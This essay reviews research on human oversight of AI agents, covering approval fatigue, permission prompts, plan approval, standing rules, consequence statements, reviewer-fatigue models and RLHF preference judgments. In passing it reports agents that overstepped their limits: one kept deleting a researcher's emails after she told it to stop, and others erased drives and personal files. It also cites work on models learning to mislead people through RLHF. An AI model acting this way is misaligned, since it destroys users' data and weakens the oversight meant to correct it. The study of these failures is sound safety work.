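When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug, and doctors often dismiss these alerts by habit. A doctor who dismisses an alert overrides the software, whereas a developer who approves an AI agent's command agrees with the agent. A preference for whatever lets work continue can explain both habits, but growing trust in machines can't explain why doctors dismiss alerts.

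The comparison doesn't prove that convenience is the cause, though. Doctors may click as they do because they have learned that most alerts don't matter, and developers because they have learned that most commands are safe. A better test would make refusing as easy as approving.

### When refusing costs no work

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to such a test. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the day continued whether participants allowed or refused it.

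The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, taking about 8 seconds per action. They allowed mild overreach more often than serious overreach. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

People didn't catch more overreach when they saw fewer prompts. Another 44 participants saw only 10 of the actions, because a model had already approved the other 8, and they blocked about 54% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules, such as "ask me before spending money". They saw about 11 prompts each and approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, more than either of the other groups. Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so that comparison is not fully randomised. Eighteen prompts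 may also be too few to tire anyone, but these results don't support the idea that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them.

### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, 1,053 testers each encountered one planted command during a coding session. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check in auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

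| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The programmer Willison notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, whereas they would have stopped about 16 if they had been equally likely to catch every command.

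Anthropic doesn't report how many of the testers' safe commands auto mode would have blocked, so the experiment doesn't show how much work auto mode would interrupt in exchange for its better protection.

### Did 50 prompts wear people down?

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

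Unless the timing was random, the testers who saw the command late may already have differed from those who saw it early. Someone who approves each request in a second gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them, so people who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful all along.

Suppose careful testers block 50% of dangerous commands and careless ones block 2%. A group with 31% careful testers would block about 17%, and a group with 6% would block about 5%. The blocking rate would fall as much as it did in the experiment without anyone becoming less careful.

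Random timing would not isolate the effect of the prompts either, because someone who has answered 50 of them has also been working longer and may be tired or hurrying to finish.

Fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the failures. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had maintained their early performance, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved 874. Some testers may have arrived with habits they had formed elsewhere, but the experiment didn't measure those.

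### Working on someone else's project

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Professionals also say they are less strict when the stakes are lower. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission request in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

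People also know more about their own projects than testers do, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of something. For both reasons, ordinary users would probably block more than 13.6% of such obvious dangers. But they have their own deadlines, and nobody is evaluating how they use the agent.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. So people do approve damaging actions in their own projects. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work. The figures also leave out the dangerous requests that people refused, so they can't show what share people catch.

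### What programmers say about their own approvals

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

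Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. So the problem isn't limited to generally careless people. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

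Wu and colleagues treat these approvals as a habit rather than as mistakes, since some are reasonable. They also hypothesize that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leave this for others to test.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners before running their survey, and the interviews suggest why people stop reading approval requests. One interviewee reads and answers every request but finds it exhausting. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. A third had three hours to deliver something, decided "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result and ship it if it worked.

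Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Skimming other requests does little harm if people save their attention for the dangerous ones, but most testers approved the planted commands. Either people overestimate how well they notice danger, or the testers didn't behave as they would have in their own projects.

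The survey can't separate tiredness from haste. For example, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skip an agent's explanation of its reasoning because of "time, fatigue, or information overload", which was a single answer option.

### Months of reviewing agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* covers a longer period, but it examines reviews of finished code rather than permission prompts. It follows 400 people who each reviewed agents' proposed changes to shared code at least ten times. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

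The paper treats the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting less, but comments would also fall if the agents were writing better code. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient about everything.

The paper also reports that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the date. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so reviewers may have had a growing backlog, and haste could explain the results just as well as habit.

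### Confident reviews of broken code

People can miss errors even when they have few decisions to make and plenty of information to inspect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed, and in the remaining two it had a defect that the checks caught. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and moved on when it passed the checks and they were satisfied. The researchers had told them that passing the checks didn't guarantee that the code was right.

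Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but these checks often couldn't have revealed the defect. One program added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose that, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

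Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners.

These people resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though not more frequent. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they had learned that the agent made mistakes.

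However, their suspicion may have been short-lived. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the test needs repeating with a larger group.

### Public reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing people's files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, including erased drives and lost personal documents, while some describe security weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone. An AI agent labelled the causes, and the researchers checked its labels.

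Human review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both.

Users in the automatic-approval cases saw no prompt, so they could not have overlooked a dangerous one. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of requests, as OpenAI's researchers did. According to Anthropic, by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. An experiment that shows every participant a prompt therefore misses one of the main ways too many prompts can do harm.

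The reports can't show how well prompts work when people do see them, because people who lose their files may complain in public, while those who refuse a bad command rarely have anything to report.

### Repetition, unclear content and haste

The experiments differ in what people saw and in how often something was wrong.

| Experiment | What people saw | Bad cases per person | Share stopped or fixed |
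|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in session | A command | 1 | About 17% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | A command | 1 | About 5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | Exact action, user's instructions and relevant history | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, every action | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 60% |
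| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | The finished code | 2 of 6 | 39% |

Unclear prompts are the explanation with the best experimental support for why people approve dangerous actions. Hossain and colleagues gave everyone the same number of decisions and changed only the information on the prompt, so repetition can't explain the difference between groups. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the basic prompt and 24% with the most detailed one. With the most detailed prompt, they also took about twice as long (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. Each group had only 20 volunteers, and half of the requests were unsafe, which is far more than a user would normally see.

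The evidence on repetition is weaker, because habituation is hard to separate from a reasonable expectation of safety. A person who has answered 50 prompts may have stopped noticing them, and habituation would have this effect even on someone who knew the danger was as high as ever. But if all 50 were harmless, that person also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and so less reason to check it. Studies could help to distinguish the two explanations by planting several dangerous commands in each session and telling people afterwards which ones they had missed. If people still blocked fewer of these commands over time, an expectation of safety would no longer be a good explanation.

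Claude Code users reject a much larger share of the agent's plans than of its permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But plans are rarer and easier to understand than commands, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

None of these experiments varied how much time people had. The evidence that haste makes people miss dangerous prompts comes from interviews and from experiments with other kinds of advice. In those experiments, short deadlines tended to make people accept more errors if they saw the AI's answer first. Haste probably makes the other problems worse too, because someone with five seconds to decide can't make sense of a command that takes a minute to understand.

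Anthropic's method could separate these causes with a few changes. The dangerous command would appear at a random point, some testers would see a plain statement of its effect, and some would have a deadline for the whole job. The agent would ask for permission more often in some sessions than in others of the same length, so that testers could be equally tired after very different numbers of prompts.

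## What should an AI agent's approval request ask and show?

Reviewers who saw the most detailed prompt refused more of the unsafe actions, but they took about 33 seconds per request. At that rate, someone reviewing 200 requests a day would spend nearly two hours on them. Designers therefore have to choose what people should judge as well as what to show them.

| Design | What the person judges | What they can miss |
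|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command, message or purchase, just before it happens | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | Mistakes the agent makes while carrying them out |
| Standing rules | A whole type of action, before any particular case comes up | Cases they didn't foresee |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Work in progress | Harm that is over before they react |

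*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, divides their supervision in much the same way. Developers set limits before delegating a task, plan it with the agent, watch and step in while the agent works, and review the result.

Most products combine several of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 deployed agent systems, of which 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval of individual actions and 14 let users write rules. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, the usual default.

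### Why users reject 39% of plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but the gap doesn't show it, because the rejection rate also depends on how often there is something to object to. Leaving aside mistaken rejections,

Share rejected = share with a flaw × share of flaws noticed

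Users who reject far fewer proposals may still be reading more carefully. If 78% of plans contained something the user would change and users noticed half of these flaws, they would reject 39% of plans. If 3% of commands were bad and users noticed every one, they would reject only 3% of commands. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that real users are much less careful with commands than in this example, but Anthropic reports no similar test with planted flaws in plans.

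There are other reasons to expect more rejections of plans. A user can turn down a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, or because reading it gave them a better idea. Rejecting a plan also causes little delay, since the agent hasn't started work, while refusing a routine command holds up a task already under way. The 39% figure shows that people use plan approval to steer the agent, but not how many dangerous steps they would catch.

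*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans when they can edit them. The 248 participants supervised a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit-card payments. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither.

| Correct results | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
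|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan, with two actions merged into one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Sound plan, which the agent usually carried out correctly | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Sound plan, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

When the plan merged two actions, the agent left one out. Editing the plan could fix this, but about nine in ten people who had the chance to edit it still got a wrong result. On the task where the plan was sound and the agent reliable, people who edited the plan made the results worse. Editing also lowered average plan quality in the other two tasks that started with a perfect plan.

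In the itinerary task, the plan correctly included a step to select an itinerary, but the agent then picked one that didn't match the user's request. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan. People who could correct individual actions did better, though more than three-quarters of them still got a wrong result.

The participants seem to have trusted any plan that looked plausible. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring how well their trust matched the plan's quality, group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the tasks with sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the tasks with imperfect ones. The participants were online workers running errands for an imaginary user, and they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A developer reading a plan for their own project would therefore probably notice more.

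### Checkpoints during a long task

An agent can also stop at a few chosen points instead of asking only at the start or before every action. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared such checkpoints with a single check at the end. Participants who found an error traced it to the first wrong step, corrected it and had the agent redo everything from there.

Suppose a task has 12 steps of 10 seconds each and the agent goes wrong at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it redoes three steps, which takes 30 seconds. But if the agent goes wrong at step 12, it redoes one step either way, and any earlier checks only add time.

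Checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%). They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

Almost every trial contained an error, and the simulated agent's stated accuracy implied that it would finish only about a third of tasks without one. Checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent. Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoints to minimise time, which works for mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing a step. If step 3 sends an email to a customer, the user has to check before that step, however reliable the agent usually is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add compulsory checkpoints for such actions.

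### Rules that say "ask"

Standing rules could remove most interruptions if they settled cases in advance, but most of the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment still required the agent to ask. Of the 113 participants, 35 wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

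People who set permission rules for an agent blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people approved 133 after an "ask" rule prompted them. Only 15 ran automatically, so careless "allow" rules were not the main reason for the difference.

Choosing an "ask" rule over "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision. When the prompt arrived, people who had written rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action.

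Part of this difference arises because people who chose "never" saw no prompts for that type of action, so a larger share of the prompts went to more lenient people. This can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in the rule-writing group, even counting those that "never" rules blocked. The separate recruitment of some rule-writers doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The gap was 25 points among people from the original random assignment, although only 16 of them had written rules.

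People who have asked for a say may feel that being consulted is itself the safeguard, and so check the request less carefully. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

A "never" rule would have worked well for private information, because every action in the experiment that involved it went beyond the user's request. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what requests were coming. "Never" rules for the other types of action blocked 11 actions that the task required.

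Rules reduced the number of prompts. People spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds without rules, but this difference could be due to chance. The saving would grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

Yan suggests letting the system propose narrower rules based on what people do. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow those messages and keep asking about messages to everyone else. It could also show people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them. Nobody in the experiment used either feature.

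Software also has to recognise which rule applies to an action. In Yan's simulation of "never" rules, a language model did the sorting. It failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered and stopped 4% of the tools they shouldn't have.

### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Some users let an agent act without approving each action, and interrupt it when they don't like what it is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users do both more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

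Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions would probably increase even if experienced users watched no more closely than beginners, because users who turn approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead.

Users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done so. The data can't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

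In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring. In an early study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight people said they were unsure when to check on the agent, even though they could take control. They had to keep watching in case something went wrong, which defeated much of the purpose of delegating the task.

Interrupting an agent also works only if the person can react before the harm is complete and if the agent then stops. Yan describes a case where a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. A control that shuts off the agent's access would have been safer than a message the agent had to read and obey.

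Monitoring is therefore best suited to work that people can undo, which may be most of what agents do. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take using its models through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions. But Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the surrounding system, so the true share could be quite different.

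The agent can also stop itself to ask the user a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. People are well placed to answer such questions because they know what they want, even when they can't judge a command. Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

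### Logs and statements of consequences

When an agent asks for approval, what it shows makes a large difference. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 reviewers made 960 decisions, and each reviewer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description (conventional) | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
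| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with a linked statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

For the agent that was supposed to send an auditor only summary totals, the full log has separate entries for selecting the raw invoice rows and creating report.csv, and the reviewer has to connect them to the pending email. The linked version puts the user's restriction at the top, then shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending the email would transfer the attachment to the auditor. It includes links to the log entries that support this. It leaves the reviewer to decide whether sending the email would break the restriction.

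Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts in any form. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt. The linked statement lowered them by about another 8 points, but after adjustment for differences between the cases, the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With 20 people per prompt, the experiment can't rule out that the statement had no effect on unsafe approvals. Reviewers did decide about five seconds faster with the statement. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the log and the statement.

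The better prompts also led reviewers to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters a lot when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. A company could show reviewers a short description of every action, show them the linked statement for every action, or have software select 50 actions to show with the linked statement and let the rest run without review. Assume those 50 include 15 of the dangerous actions.

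| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions that run | Legitimate actions refused | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of all 1,000 | 11 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Linked statement for all 1,000 | 5 | 139 | 9.2 hours |
| Linked statement for 50 | 9 | 5 | 28 minutes |

Showing the linked statement for every request stops the largest number of dangerous actions, but the review takes more than a working day. Showing it for only 50 selected requests is safer than showing a short description of every request and takes about a tenth of the time. But if the software selected only 10 of the dangerous actions, 12 dangerous actions would run, one more than with the short descriptions. These figures use the error rates and median times from the experiment. Reviewers who rarely saw a dangerous request would probably miss more of them.

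A consequence statement can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues designed software that traces which files the agent used to create other files, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. Their reviewers saw only correct statements, so we don't know whether people would notice an incorrect or incomplete one. The researchers recommend testing this next.

### When a clearer record makes people overconfident

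*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a clearer record of an agent's work can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. The paper reports three studies of a web-searching agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, usually because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed. The estimate appeared in a long record of pages visited and buttons clicked, which many participants found tiring to read.

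The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the original record. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record.

Participants were right about 37 of 48 answers with the new display and 35 of 48 without it. When they correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the display and 271 without it. But their average confidence was also higher with the display, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 4.2. The increase was largest when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8.

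In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the linked statement than with the full log. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.143 with the statement and 0.164 with the log.

The green ticks may explain the difference. A tick marks a requirement as met, whereas people reading the consequence statement have to judge that for themselves. The ticks were also based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The consequence statement came from an independent record of what the agent had done. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the studies were small and used different tasks. An experiment could test it by adding ticks to the consequence statement for some reviewers and making some of the ticks wrong.

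People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Plan approval carries a similar risk, because a sensible list of steps can reassure people even if the agent then does the work badly.

### A model of reviewer fatigue

If people get worse at reviewing as they do more of it, sending them every action could let more dangerous ones through than sending them a selection. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simple formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

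r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. The chance of catching a problem then falls by two percentage points per review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions, 83 of which counted as dangerous because they should have needed approval or been blocked. A language model scored how risky each action was, and the riskiest went to the simulated reviewer. With C = 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones (about 35). Sending every action for review let through 57% (about 47).

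The harm comes from reviewing safe actions, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. An unnecessary review at the start of a long queue moves every later action one place down. Each of the 40 actions on the falling part of the curve then becomes two percentage points less likely to be caught if it is dangerous. If all 40 were dangerous, the reviewer would catch 0.8 fewer on average. About two-thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous, so each unnecessary early review reduced the expected number of catches by about 0.5. In a session where only 2% were dangerous, the reduction would be about 0.016 per review, although there would be many more unnecessary reviews.

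Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. A fresh reviewer in the model catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. If breaks fully restored attention, a reviewer who rested after every 25 actions would catch every dangerous one, and the best policy would be to send every action for review. The model shows that more review can reduce safety, but a company can't use it to decide how many requests to send.

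It also depends on one person's view of what is dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing different reviewers, a "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 safe and a "cautious" one called 45 safe.

### Design advice, graded by its evidence

In the table below, "moderate" means a controlled experiment found a clear benefit, "weak" means the evidence is small, uncertain or indirect, and "untested" means the advice is based only on reasoning.

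| Advice | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show the exact action, the user's instructions and the relevant history | Moderate | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues |
| Let people correct the agent's choices as well as its plan | Moderate | More correct itineraries in the experiment by He and colleagues, but no consistent gain on other tasks |
| Check early in a long task | Moderate for saving time, untested for preventing harm | Zhou and colleagues |
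| State the combined consequence and link it to the evidence | Weak | Faster decisions, but an uncertain effect on unsafe approvals |
| Point out the agent's assumptions and avoid ticks that repeat its own claims | Weak | Three studies of 12 people by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Send fewer safe actions for review | Weak | An assumed fatigue curve, and no better blocking with fewer prompts in Yan's experiment |
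| Replace broad "ask" rules with narrower rules that settle cases | Untested | Yan found the problem but did not test the remedy |
| Ask before irreversible actions and let people interrupt the rest | Untested | Usage data from Anthropic, which don't measure missed harm |

The advice about irreversible actions is worth following even without an experiment to support it, because asking interrupts people little if such actions are rare. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a proposed framework for agents that operate a computer, also recommends matching the kind of oversight to the possible damage. In this framework, low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends that agents prefer actions people can reverse, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message, or moving a file to a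 recycle bin instead of erasing it.

For the invoice email, the agent would save a draft and then ask for approval to send it. The request would quote the user's instruction to send only summary totals, name the file and the auditor, and state that the file contains raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that added them. It would also state that nobody can recall the email once it is sent.

The request should also offer an answer besides "send" and "don't send". Four of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Here the obvious alternative is "replace the rows with totals and show me again", which would let the user fix the mistake without writing the email themselves.

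## What do limited time and two-way choices do to scalable oversight?

Wrongly approving the invoice email gives one auditor data they shouldn't have, but if a developer trains a model on the same person's judgments, a mistake can affect every answer the model writes afterwards. Developers want these judgments even on work that people can't fully check, such as a long program or a claim about an unfamiliar science. Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge such work. In most experiments on it, people choose between two answers, sometimes under a time limit.

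### From a choice to a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the usual way human judgments enter training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. A model writes two answers to a question, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them.
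3. They train the first model to write answers that score highly.

People see few of the answers in the third step because asking them every time would cost too much. Developers also use the choices to compare models, by counting how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

When a question is too hard for the person in the first step, AI can help. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the person decides which is right. In a critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer before the person rates it. The verdict can serve as the reward, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

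Reward models commonly turn choices into scores with this formula:

P(person picks A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Under the formula, people should pick A 73% of the time if A scores 1 and B scores 0, and also if A scores 11 and B scores 10. Choices between two answers therefore show how far apart their scores are, but not whether either answer is good.

### Two wrong answers

Suppose a rater must choose between two answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. Answer A is 1859 and answer B is 1914. Both are wrong, since it opened in 1869, but A is closer and may include a convincing detail about the digging, which did begin in 1859. The rater will probably pick A.

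| What the rater thinks | Two-way choice | With two more options |
|---|---|---|
| A is right and B is wrong | A | A |
| Both are wrong, but A is closer | A | Both wrong |
| No idea, so guesses A | A | Can't tell |

All three raters add "A beats B" to the training data. Another pair comparing 1859 with 1869 could undo the harm, but on the hardest questions the model may almost never write the right answer, so no such pair will exist.

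Some datasets do offer more options. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) could mark "Neither response is valid", but only in egregious cases. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) included "Both bad / cannot judge" among its four labels. This label combines two situations that developers should handle differently, by giving both answers a low score if they are bad but asking someone else who can judge them if the rater can't.

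There is a reasonable case for forcing a choice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties because they don't help to show which of two models people prefer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people agreed with one another more when they compared two items than when they rated items one at a time. Comparisons also avoid differences in how people use a rating scale, where one person gave the highest or lowest rating 10% of the time and another 81%. Forced choices can also reveal preferences that ties hide. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looked at 3,662 pairs in which an AI judge had given both answers the same score although one was better. When the judge had to compare the two answers directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time.

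These results support asking which answer is better, but not as the only question. Adding a second question, "Is the better one correct?", would keep the advantages of a forced choice and still catch the two wrong dates.

Adding an option also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The AI judges in *Thumb on the scale* (2026) could abstain by stating confidence below 0.4. None did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest stated confidence was 0.56.

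### Judging against the clock

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked 194 online workers to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Workers had 90 seconds with the story and another 30 to choose an answer, and running out of time counted as a mistake. Some also saw short quotations supporting each answer, and others saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer.

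Workers were right 63–70% of the time with only the story, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments. Each range reflects the different ways the researchers chose the incorrect answer option. The arguments didn't help, and neither did the round of counter-arguments that Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

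A pilot for the first experiment tested limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found that accuracy hardly changed. This is the most direct test of judging time in research on scalable oversight, but a weak one. Even the longest limit was too short to read the story, since someone who reads 250 words a minute would finish only a tenth of it in 120 seconds. Most workers in the main experiment also answered before time ran out, typically after 54 to 69 seconds, perhaps because they were paid per question. The pilot shows that an extra minute of skimming adds little, but not how much 20 minutes would add.

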